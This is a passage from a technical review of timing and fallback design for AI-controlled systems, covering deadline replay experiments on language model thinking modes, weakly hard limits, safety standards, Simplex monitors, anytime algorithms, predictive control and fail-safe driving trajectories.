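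The main experiment was a replay. The researchers collected one answer from each mode for 1,200 new decisions, using a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, and then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times. Since the answers stayed the same, the replay shows which ones a deadline removes. These are the results at 2.1 seconds:

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
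| Average gain of on-time answers | 0.0504 | 0.0509 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.0444 | 0.2511 |
| Gain predicted by the shortcut | 0.0483 | 0.0470 |
| Gain delivered | 0.0485 | 0.0230 |

The late thinking answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones. The shortcut predicted that the two modes would do about equally well, but thinking delivered less than half as much as fast mode. The shortcut overstated thinking's advantage by 0.0241 points per decision, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0165 to 0.0317. These predictions average over 12 groups of similar decisions. Without that grouping, the shortcut predicts 0.0726 for thinking, three times what thinking delivered.

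In thinking mode, 96% of the answers that arrived on time involved no reasoning, because the model can choose to skip it. When the fallback is to reject, only an acceptance can improve on it, and 186 of thinking mode's 231 acceptances came too late. A repeat with 300 new decisions found a similar overstatement of 0.0191, but this time thinking mode delivered slightly more than fast mode, a difference that could be chance. The evidence for the shortcut's error is therefore stronger than the evidence about which mode is better.

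Delivered value also depends on the fallback, so a figure for it applies only to the fallback used in scoring. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if every late one led to acceptance, thinking's deficit at 2.1 seconds grew from 0.025 to 0.222. At 4 and 6 seconds, the shortcut now understated thinking's advantage.

A busy server makes more answers late. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on a single GPU with a deadline of 45 seconds. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of thinking answers were valid and on time. With 56, only 1.4% were. The server's total output tripled, so an operator watching throughput would have seen an improvement, but each answer came out at about half the speed. An answer of n tokens arrives on time only if, roughly,

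n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

where r is its speed in tokens per second, s is the deadline and t₀ is the time of the first token. The limit fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, while the median thinking answer at the higher load needed about 1,260. Fast answers were only seven tokens long and all arrived on time. The requests came in artificial bursts, so ordinary traffic might cause different delays.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, showed no clear effect. Its average loss was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, and thinking's advantage grew by 0.015 points between the short and long deadlines. Chance could explain both differences. Sonnet's fast mode was already almost as good as Haiku's thinking mode, so thinking may have had little room to help. But effects of a few hundredths of a point remain possible, so the study does not show that stronger models avoid the problem.

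A further comparison, with extra difficult decisions, suggests that they don't always. The median response time of Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. Its answers were worth 0.454 points on average, but with a 2.1-second deadline it delivered only 0.047, while Sonnet's fast mode delivered 0.284. However, choosing a model by the shortcut instead of by delivered value changed the outcome in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The shortcut may therefore give the wrong value for a model without leading to the wrong choice.

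The task is artificial, and an exact calculation makes these decisions at least as well as any language model could. Each test covered a single decision, and all the hosted models came from one company. Hard decisions may take longer and offer more to gain, so the replay does not prove that thinking made the answers more valuable. The size of the effect may be different in a car or a hospital. However, the error formula is plain arithmetic and applies to any system that replaces late answers with a fallback.

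### Writing the requirement

A requirement for the cut-off should consist of clauses that engineers can check. The table applies four such clauses to the warehouse robot, which has one second to respond to a fallen pallet and whose fallback is to brake.

| Clause | General form | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system releases some output by the deadline. | A command reaches the wheels within one second of the pallet falling. |
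| Permitted set | At every possible cut-off, the output lies in the permitted set. | The command is to brake, or to follow a route on which the robot can stop before reaching anything unchecked. |
| Label | Every output carries the label "finished", "partial" or "fallback". | The controller and the log receive the label with the command. |
| Value | Delivered value is no worse than the fallback's. | Over the specified situations, the robot does at least as well as if it had braked every time. |

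Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, can express the release and permitted-set clauses precisely. If G means "at all times" and F≤D means "at some point within the next D seconds", they become:

G (start → F≤D release)

G (release → output ∈ P)

The release formula requires an output within D seconds of the start of every computation, and the permitted-set formula requires every released output to belong to the permitted set P. The system has to satisfy both, because one that never released anything would satisfy the permitted-set formula, and one that sent random commands on time would satisfy the release formula.

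The permitted-set formula does not include the cut-off time, so it has to hold whenever the cut-off comes, even in the first millisecond, before the model has produced anything. A permitted output must therefore exist before the computation starts. P also changes as the robot moves, so a route that was acceptable when planning began may no longer be when the command is sent. The software has to check the output against P when releasing it, quickly and without knowing the ideal answer.

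The permitted set should also exclude any output that could cause a disaster. A rule based only on expected value would accept a small risk of disaster if the usual gain were large enough, and it is difficult to estimate realistically how bad a disaster would be. In the laboratory, both "accept" and "reject" are permitted, and only the value clause distinguishes a good decision from a bad one.

The next component can use the label to decide how far to trust the output. Engineers can also use it to count fallbacks and calculate delivered value from the logs.

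To check the value clause, engineers average each answer's gain over the fallback, counting late and invalid answers as zero gain, and require the average to be at least zero. Haiku's thinking mode passes at 2.1 seconds, with an average gain of 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033), even though fast mode did better in the same run. As with percentiles, engineers should apply the clause separately to crowded and empty aisles. A robot that always brakes would satisfy all four clauses, so the requirement also needs a target for how much useful work the robot does. The section on testing describes how to check each clause.

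*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes how to turn a formal specification into a monitor that runs alongside the AI and triggers the safe state when it detects a violation. For the release clause, waiting for a violation would be too late, because it appears only once the deadline has passed. The monitor has to act at the cut-off, while there is still time to switch to the fallback.

### Limits on repeated misses

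Under these clauses an output always arrives, but it may be the fallback every time. Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, introduced a way to limit this for systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines in a known pattern. The usual form of a weakly hard limit is:

at most m misses in any k consecutive cycles

If m is 0, the deadline is hard. *SAW* (2020) explains that engineers can still prove a system is safe when m is larger, but not when the deadline is soft and allows any number of misses. In an example from *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023), two misses in a row break a limit of one in four but satisfy a limit of two in four.

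The requirement should state the limit in words, because the notation varies. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) defines four kinds of limit, which count either misses or successes, in total or in a row. *REPOSE* (2026) uses the same pair of numbers first for the minimum number of deadlines met and later for the maximum number missed, so "(2, 10)" could allow eight misses in ten cycles or only two.

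Weakly hard limits and percentiles cover different risks, so a requirement may need both. At ten plans per second, a 99% target permits 360 late plans an hour, which could all come in one stretch of 36 seconds. A weakly hard limit of two late plans in any ten consecutive plans rules this out, but it permits up to 7,200 late plans an hour if they are evenly spread.

The values of m and k should come from the controlled system. In the first section's example, the robot's distance from its intended line halves with each fresh command and grows by half with each stale one. After ten cycles with six misses, the robot is still closer to its line than when it began, since 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ is about 0.7. But if the six misses come in a row, a robot that starts 10 centimetres off its line drifts more than a metre from it before recovering. With 25 centimetres of clearance, that robot can tolerate two stale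 commands in a row, which take it to 22.5 centimetres, but not a third, so the space around it sets a much tighter limit than stability does.

The system has to enforce such a limit, because a low miss rate does not guarantee it. If each cycle has a 1% chance of missing, independently of the others, a robot that plans ten times a second will exceed two misses in ten a little more than once an hour. Real misses come in clusters, so it would probably happen more often. *Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems* (Bernat and Cayssials, 2001) describes a scheduler that normally uses any convenient method but switches to a "panic mode" when it is about to break the limit. Engineers can verify in advance that tasks in panic mode will meet their deadlines. After two misses within the last nine cycles, the robot would either switch to a simple planner with a known worst-case execution time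 or come to a full stop.

The requirement therefore has a fifth clause: the fallback replaces the model's answer in at most m of any k consecutive cycles, and the system switches to a verified mode before exceeding this limit.

### What safety standards require about timing

Functional-safety standards set out how engineers should show that electronic systems remain safe when something goes wrong. Under ISO 26262, the main one for road vehicles, the system must detect a fault and respond within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between the fault and the hazardous event it could cause. A planner that is late only because the road is crowded fits better under the companion standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough.

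ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. In the final draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024, the headings on requirements, architecture, data and verification mention uncertainty, metrics and thresholds, but not deadlines or execution time. A deadline can still come from requirements for the rest of the vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says the standard recommends deriving the AI's safety requirements from sources that include its functional requirements and the safety requirements allocated to it. A response within 700 milliseconds could be one of those requirements.

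This works only if someone has already calculated the 700 milliseconds. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken the vehicle's overall safety target down into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that they have not done so for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over.

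Outside road vehicles, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions, such as the warehouse robot's braking fallback, that guard AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, and the certification company Nemko notes that it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, closed in April 2026.

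Industrial machinery has more concrete timing mechanisms. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages that uses sequence numbers and a watchdog timer, which detects when an expected message has not arrived. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses the worst-case time of a robot's perception software to calculate how far the robot must stay from people. The researchers estimated that time from 10,000 runs, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

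These mechanisms deal with whether a message arrives in time, but the developer still has to specify what it may contain. Even "stop" may not be a safe message. A wheeled robot can brake and stay where it is, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* mentions a recent approach in which the stop is a controlled movement into a minimum-risk condition, so the robot has to keep computing after it receives the order to stop.

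## Building the system so that a safe answer is always ready

Under the permitted-set clause, a permitted output must exist before the main computation starts. Engineers can arrange this by starting the computation with a quick, rough answer, keeping a simpler program on standby, or saving the last answer that passed a check.

### A mandatory part and optional refinement

Jane Liu and colleagues developed imprecise computation around 1990. It splits a task into a mandatory part, which produces a rough but usable answer, and optional parts that improve it. Engineers reserve enough time for the worst case of every mandatory part, and the optional parts share the remaining time. If the warehouse robot's planner needs at most 80 milliseconds for a rough route and up to two seconds for the best one, engineers have to guarantee it only 80 milliseconds.

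In *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They divided an image classifier into stages of several layers, with an early exit after each stage that gives a label and a confidence. The first stages are mandatory and the rest are optional. A scheduler chooses which image gets the next stage on the GPU by predicting how much confidence another stage would add. The most accurate of the three prediction rules they compared assumes that each stage halves the gap between the current confidence and 100%.

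Suppose two images have passed the mandatory stage, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and there is time for two more stages. By the halving rule, one more stage would raise the first image to 0.95. Two more would raise the second to 0.75 and then 0.875. The scheduler gives both stages to the second image because that would raise total confidence by 0.375, while giving each image one stage would raise it by only 0.3. In the experiments, the method raised overall accuracy by 10% to 20% with almost no missed deadlines.

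The GPU cannot interrupt a stage that has started, so Yao and colleagues subtract the length of one stage from every deadline. Computing the extra outputs also takes time. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), a study of object detectors with early exits, distinguishes two ways to handle this. In hard anytime inference, the network computes an output at every exit it passes, so an answer is ready when the stop signal comes, but most of these outputs are never used. In soft anytime inference, it computes an output only after the signal, which saves work but requires the designer to leave time for the exit to run.

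Imprecise computation guarantees an answer by the deadline, but the answer may be wrong. If an image has a wrong label with a confidence of 0.95, the scheduler treats it as almost finished and spends its time on other images. The scheduler also counts all images equally unless the designer gives some of them more weight. If many images arrive at once, there may not be enough time for even the mandatory parts of the computation, so the system still needs a default that requires no computation.

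### Choosing the network before each run

A system can also keep several networks and choose one that should finish in time. *ALERT* (Wan, Santriaji and colleagues, 2019) measured 42 image classifiers on one server. The fastest ran almost 18 times as fast as the slowest, and the most accurate made about an eighth as many errors as the least accurate. Each classifier's running time varied little between images but a lot when other programs competed for the hardware.

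ALERT therefore tracks how much slower the computer is running than it did during earlier measurements. Like the later SlackDrive, it allows for both the average slowdown and its variation. After each run, ALERT revises these two figures with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy data. It then uses them to predict the running time of every network, including those that have not run recently. It also sets a power limit for the processor and subtracts its own worst-case running time from the deadline. ALERT made 27% fewer errors than methods that adapt only the network or only the hardware settings.

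ALERT estimates the slowdown from past runs, so the first run after a sudden slowdown may still be late. Wan and colleagues promise only probabilistic guarantees, because hard guarantees would require much more conservative settings. ALERT can also choose among anytime networks. With these, a wrong forecast may make the answer less accurate but need not leave the system without one.

Later schedulers combine the choice of network with early exits. Each time the GPU becomes free, *EdgeServing* (2026) chooses which network to run next, which exit to stop at and how many inputs to process together. It relies on a table of percentile running times. An urgent input that arrives just after a batch has started must wait for the batch to finish. *UniExit* (2026) extends early-exit scheduling to language models and reports that over 95% of answers met their deadlines when one workload ran alone or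 when a local device shared the work with the cloud. With these schedulers, the system uses its fallback less often but still needs one.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified main controller with a simple, verified one. According to Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. A monitor selects which one is in control.

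The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines as one from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Checking only whether the system is safe now is not enough. A robot that is half a metre from a pallet and moving at 2 metres per second has not hit anything, but it needs a metre to stop.

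For a system with linear dynamics, engineers can calculate a recoverable region in the form

xᵀPx < 1

where x is the state and P is a matrix that they compute together with the safety controller. The region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more variables. Suppose the robot's state consists of its distance from the intended line and its heading error, and the region is

(distance / 0.5 m)² + (heading error / 20°)² < 1

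At 0.3 metres and 10 degrees, the sum is 0.61 and the complex controller may continue. At 0.4 metres and 15 degrees, it is 1.2. Each error would be acceptable on its own, but the safety controller may not be able to correct both in time.

The monitor checks only at intervals, so it has to switch some distance inside the boundary. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the region by the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the time between checks. If the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second and the monitor checks every 100 milliseconds, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so it must brake at the first check that shows less than 1.2 metres of free floor ahead. If the monitor's result can also arrive 200 milliseconds late, the threshold rises to 1.6 metres.

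Abdi and colleagues describe a less cautious rule. The monitor calculates which states the system could reach if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. It switches to the safety controller if any of those states breaks a limit. This gives the complex controller more freedom but takes more computation in every cycle.

A boundary that is too cautious makes the system switch when it doesn't need to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by certifying separate regions for different conditions in advance. While the system runs, the monitor assembles the region that fits the current situation. On a path-following robot, the monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Both times are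 short compared with the control period, although the worst case is about 150 times the average.

### What happens when the monitor is slow

The effect of a slow monitor depends on which command reaches the motors by default. If the complex controller keeps control until the monitor objects, a late objection can come after the system has left the recoverable region. Abdi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of work in each cycle:

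1. The safety controller runs first and puts its command in the buffer that the motors read.
2. The complex controller computes its own command.
3. The monitor checks the complex controller's command and, if it is safe, puts it in the buffer instead.

If the complex controller or the monitor is late, the motors receive the safe command that is already in the buffer. Safety then depends on the safety controller finishing on time in every cycle. To guard against a crash, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer if the safety controller has not finished on time. This works only if the computer can restart and run the safety controller again before the deadline, which may be possible for a small embedded computer but is unlikely for one that has to load a large neural network.

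The slow, unpredictable software can also run separately. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a neural network and Linux in one virtual machine, and the sensors, motors, monitor and safety controller in another. A hypervisor, the software that divides a computer between virtual machines, limits interference between the two. If the network misses its deadline, the monitor can switch to the safety controller. The team tested the design on a rover and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the complex controller regains control only when the state is well inside the boundary.

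Even on separate virtual machines, the two controllers can still depend on the same sensors, power, processors, memory and communication. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists these shared resources among the things that the safety case for such a system must examine. If both controllers rely on a camera that has failed to detect the pallet, the safety controller will not brake for it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the two controllers different algorithms or different kinds of sensors.

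Simplex remains a common proposal for newer AI systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to controllers that use large general-purpose models for perception and planning. The safety controller is practical to verify because it only has to keep the system safe, not do everything the large model can do.

### Storing a checked sequence of commands

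For some systems, no one knows how to verify a safety controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check a complete backup plan in every cycle. The complex controller proposes one command. A second controller, also unverified, extends it into a sequence that should end safely, such as "drive on for 100 milliseconds, then brake to a stop". A monitor then checks the sequence by simulating it or by calculating every state it could lead to.

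If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and sends its first command. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the monitor discards the sequence and sends the next command from the one it stored earlier. A slow monitor therefore makes the robot brake unnecessarily but does not leave it without a safe command.

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence in memory. In each cycle, it either replaces this sequence with another that has passed the check or continues with the rest of the old one, which is still safe. It therefore always has a safe sequence, even if the two controllers are wrong, late or stuck in a loop.

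The argument depends on the monitor's model of the world. The stored sequence has to be safe under every disturbance the model includes, but a model of an empty aisle does not include a falling pallet. The sequence must also end in a behaviour the system can continue indefinitely. A robot can usually stay stopped, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect. Backup trajectories for cars, which the driving section covers, use the same idea.

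### Predictive control with an unfinished optimisation

Model predictive control plans a fixed number of moves, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. For a system with complicated dynamics, finding the best plan may take longer than one control cycle. In *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) established conditions under which the controller can use an unfinished plan and still be stable, meaning that the system settles at its target.

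*Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) gives a practical version of the method. In each cycle, the controller takes its previous plan, removes the move it has just made and adds a new one at the end. This shifted plan is ready before the optimisation starts. The optimiser can replace it only with a plan that satisfies all the constraints and does at least as well on the controller's objective. If it finds none in time, the controller uses the shifted plan.

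Stability follows from the way the cost changes. A plan's cost is the sum of a cost for each step and a terminal cost for the state in which the plan ends. Every plan must end in a region around the target where a simple controller is known to work. There, one more move by that controller has to satisfy

cost of the extra step + new terminal cost ≤ old terminal cost

The shifted plan no longer includes the step that the system has just completed, and the extra step at the end adds nothing overall, so

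cost of the new plan ≤ cost of the shifted plan ≤ cost of the old plan − cost of the completed step

Suppose the old plan has step costs of 16, 9 and 4 and a terminal cost of 5, for a total of 34. After the first step, the shifted plan costs at most 18. If the optimiser finds a plan that costs 15 before the cut-off, the controller uses it; otherwise it uses the shifted plan. Either way, the total falls by at least 16, the cost of the first step. The total cannot go below zero, and every step has a positive cost while the system is away from its target, so the step costs must shrink towards zero and the system must approach the target. A further technical condition limits the plan's cost near the target.

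A robot that only checks whether each new plan is feasible could choose a detour in every cycle and never arrive. Comparing the new plan's objective value with that of the shifted plan prevents this, and is much easier than finding the best plan.

When a control task is late, the shifted plan can also replace two common responses that Xu and colleagues describe, repeating the last command and sending a command of zero. If the robot is halfway round a bend, repeating the last command keeps it turning at the same rate and a zero command may stop it turning, while the shifted plan straightens it out at the right point.

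The argument so far assumes an exact model. Pannocchia and colleagues prove that the method also tolerates small disturbances and measurement errors, and that it is as robust to these as a controller that always finds the best plan. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, extend the result to cases where a small change in the state can make the best plan's cost jump. They replace strict limits on the state with penalties, because no controller can guarantee that the state stays within strict limits under disturbances.

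A stable controller can still hit something. If a pallet falls onto the planned route, the shifted plan is no longer feasible and the stability proof does not apply. In every cycle, the system has to check the shifted plan against the latest sensor data and brake if the plan is no longer feasible. It also has to store the last feasible plan separately from the optimiser's working copy, because some optimisers produce infeasible plans before they find a good one.

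### Running a contract algorithm for 1, 2, 4 and 8 units

The schedule from the first section makes a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, each time for twice as long (1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on). Even in the worst case, the last completed run fills at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, point out that the worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the program has spent the time but does not yet have the answer. Suppose the last completed run took 2ᵏ units and the next, of 2ᵏ⁺¹ units, is about to finish. The time elapsed is almost

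1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 1

Dividing by the length of the completed run gives

(2ᵏ⁺² − 1) / 2ᵏ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. In the worst case, the interruptible version therefore needs a computer up to four times as fast to match a contract algorithm that knew the cut-off.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a limit of b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5, 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proves that no sequence of runs on one processor does better than doubling, even if the growth rate varies.

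More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues assign the runs to m processors in turn, making each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one. They prove that the best possible factor is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

This is 4 for one processor, 2.6 for two, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten.

A designer who knows roughly when the cut-off will come can also choose the length of the first run to suit it. Suppose the robot's planner usually has 900 milliseconds but sometimes less. If the first run takes 59 milliseconds, the fourth takes 472 and finishes at 885, just in time. If the first run takes 61, the fourth would finish at 915, so at 900 the robot has only the answer from the third run, which took 244. Using the performance profile from the first section, the quality is about 0.91 when the first run takes 59 milliseconds and about 0.70 when it takes 61.

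The factor of four applies only once the first run has finished. Until then the system has no answer, so it needs a default one from the start. Bernstein and colleagues also assume that longer runs never give worse answers. If a longer run can give a worse answer, the system needs a way to score the answers.

### Keeping a language model off the fast path

A language model may take seconds to answer, so it cannot directly control something that needs a command every 100 milliseconds, but it can still set the policy for a faster program. Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, tested this in a simulation in which cars send perception tasks to roadside servers. Some tasks, such as detecting obstacles, are urgent, while others, such as updating maps, can wait. A conventional scheduler assigns every task using simple arithmetic. Language model agents adjust the scheduler's settings once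 every 40 tasks, for example by changing how much to delay less urgent tasks.

In a live test with 200 tasks, the agents made 27 calls to a small Claude model. The calls took 3.0 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 4.3 seconds. The scheduler does not wait for a reply. If none has arrived, it uses the last policy it accepted or a preset default, so it always has a valid policy. Replies must follow a fixed format so that the scheduler can reject malformed ones.

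Under a steady load, the conventional scheduler completed 90.2% of time-critical tasks on time, and adding the language model made no difference. When 40 extra safety-critical tasks arrived partway through, the figure fell to 75.7%, and the language model raised it to 76.3%. This gain was statistically significant but small, since a scheduler with perfect knowledge of the future would have achieved about 83%. When a server failed, the model gave no significant benefit.

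Even this gain may be hard to obtain in practice. The main simulations used cached replies. Zakerian measured live response times separately and notes that, at realistic arrival rates, the replies would come too late for the tasks they were meant for. The scheduler would then run mainly on old policies. In a surge, the last accepted policy would probably date from before the surge, so it would be out of date in the one situation where the language model helped.

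### Deadline gates

A deadline gate compares a planner's expected running time with the deadline before the planner starts, and substitutes a faster planner if the first would take too long. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests one in a simulated power grid, where a controller asks 40 households to use less electricity when the network is overloaded. A language model helps choose among four planning methods and writes the messages to households, while ordinary code produces the detailed plans.

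Without the gate, the controller chose hierarchical planning, which divides the required savings among parts of the network. With deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, planning was late nine times per simulated day. The gate substituted a step-by-step planner at 2 seconds and a small search over two candidate plans at 4 seconds, and no planning was late. With deadlines of 8 and 30 seconds, the gate did not need to intervene.

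The substitution had unusually little downside because the gate replaced a slow planner that was also a bad one. In a separate comparison, hierarchical planning had the worst score of the four methods, at 2,388 against 1,277 for search, where lower is better. Where the slower planner is better, a gate would reduce the quality of the plans. A simple rule seems to be enough for choosing a planner. Using search whenever it fitted the deadline, and the step-by-step planner otherwise, did as well as a statistical model trained to choose among the planners.

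A more serious limitation is that the researchers assigned the planners' running times instead of measuring them. When they timed real calls to Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in the main experiments, the median was 2.46 seconds but the 95th percentile was 23.68 seconds. A gate that relied on the median would admit this model for a 4-second deadline, even though at least one call in twenty would take more than 23 seconds. De Curtò and de Zarzà suggest that a gate should estimate the probability that a call will finish on time. Some calls will still be late, so the faster planner's answer should be ready before the slow call begins.

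### Comparing the designs

| Design | What engineers must verify | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise computation | The mandatory part's worst-case time and the safety of its answer | Reserved time and extra outputs | A burst of tasks, or an early answer that is confident but wrong |
| Choosing a network before each run (ALERT) | The running time and accuracy of each network | Memory for several networks, and lower accuracy under load | A sudden slowdown |
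| Simplex | The safety controller, the monitor and the switching boundary | Unnecessary switches if the boundary is too cautious | A late monitor if the complex controller has control by default, or a fault that affects both controllers |
| Black-Box Simplex | The monitor, its model of the system and the first stored sequence | A check of a whole sequence in every cycle | A stored sequence that has gone stale |
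| Suboptimal predictive control | The model, the first plan and the controller near the target | A check of feasibility and cost in every cycle | A large disturbance or a new obstacle |
| Doubling the running time | That the first run finishes before the earliest cut-off | Up to three quarters of the computing time | A cut-off during the first run |
| Language model on the slow path | The fast program under every policy the model can set | Policies that lag behind events | A stored policy that has gone stale |
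| Deadline gate | The distribution of each planner's running time | Weaker plans when time is short | An unexpectedly slow call |

A stored answer should have an expiry time. Suppose the robot's stored route keeps it at least 2.1 metres from the nearest person, and people in the warehouse walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. Someone could reach the route in 1.4 seconds. The robot needs one second to stop, so it can follow the stored route for 0.4 seconds before it has to start braking.

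The 0.4 seconds start at the sensor reading the route is based on, not when the planner finishes. If a language model takes three seconds to answer, its answer is based on data that is three seconds old, and a car at 18 metres per second travels 54 metres in that time. The system therefore has to check a late answer against current data before storing it, as it would a new one. If an agent has already begun to change something, its stored answer may also need to include steps for undoing half-finished actions.

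## Driving: what a car does when its plan is late

For a car, the stored answer is a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a way to always keep a safe one ready. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let the car follow a new plan only after software has verified it. Every verified plan includes an emergency trajectory that keeps the car safe, usually by stopping it. If the next plan is late or fails the check, the car continues with the verified plan it already has.

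### Fail-safe trajectories

The ordinary planner produces a comfortable intended trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. A separate program then calculates every place those road users could legally reach. Even in normal traffic, the intended trajectory often crosses one of these places a few seconds ahead, so the car could not drive if it rejected every such plan. The program therefore finds the last moment at which the car can still avoid all these places, and attaches the emergency trajectory there. Pek and Althoff call this moment the time-to-react.

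Suppose a car plans every half second and is travelling at 12 metres per second. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres and two seconds to stop. A delivery van is stopped in its lane, so the car has to stop within 30 metres. The car's stored trajectory is to drive on for 1.5 seconds, which takes it 18 metres, and then brake.

In the first cycle, from 0 to 0.5 seconds, the car covers 6 metres. Meanwhile the van turns off the road, leaving the lane free up to a junction 48 metres from the starting point. The planner finishes on time, and the new trajectory passes the check. The car can now drive on until 3 seconds, 36 metres from the starting point, before braking, and still stop at the junction. It commits to this trajectory and deletes the old one.

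In the second cycle, from 0.5 to 1 second, the planner overruns. The car is at 12 metres and has no new plan, so it stays on the trajectory it committed to at 0.5 seconds. That trajectory allows another two seconds of normal driving, which gives the planner four more cycles to produce a verified plan. If none has arrived by 3 seconds, the car brakes and stops at the junction at 5 seconds. It can resume normal driving as soon as a new plan passes the check, even while it is braking.

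If the planner had also overrun in the first cycle and the next two, the car would have braked at 1.5 seconds for a van that was no longer there. As in Black-Box Simplex, late plans cause some unnecessary braking but no collision, as long as the check was right. The proof uses the same induction, starting with a stationary car.

The emergency trajectory can include a swerve into the next lane, but the planner considers one only if braking alone isn't enough. At high speed, a swerve needs much less road than a stop. In Pek and Althoff's simple model, moving over by 3.5 metres takes about 1.5 seconds, given a steering delay of 0.2 seconds and a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 46 metres in that time, while stopping takes 84 metres with a brake delay of 0.3 seconds. At 12 metres per second, the swerve needs slightly more road than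 the stop, 18 metres compared with 16.

### What the guarantee assumes

Behind a moving vehicle, the car is safe if it keeps a distance of at least

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·δ

where v is its own speed, a its braking deceleration and δ its brake delay, while w and b are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The formula applies when the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. If both are travelling at 12 metres per second, the car brakes at 6 and the other at up to 8, and the delay is 0.3 seconds, the distance is 12 − 9 + 3.6 = 6.6 metres.

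A vehicle that hits something stops much faster than it could by braking. If it stopped dead, the middle term would vanish and the car would need 15.6 metres. Pek and Althoff accept this risk because the other driver would have broken a traffic rule and the car would not be to blame. A related 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, calls this standard "legal safety". Under it, the car never causes an accident provided that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, though it can still be involved in one.

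Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, list the limits they place on other road users. Together with two assumptions from Pek and Althoff, they come to this:

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking stay within fixed limits | A vehicle that crashes, or a person who starts to run |
| Vehicles do not speed up beyond a set speed | A speeding driver |
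| Nobody reverses in a lane or moves into an oncoming one | A van backing up, or a driver overtaking |
| Vehicles behind keep a safe distance | A driver who follows too closely |
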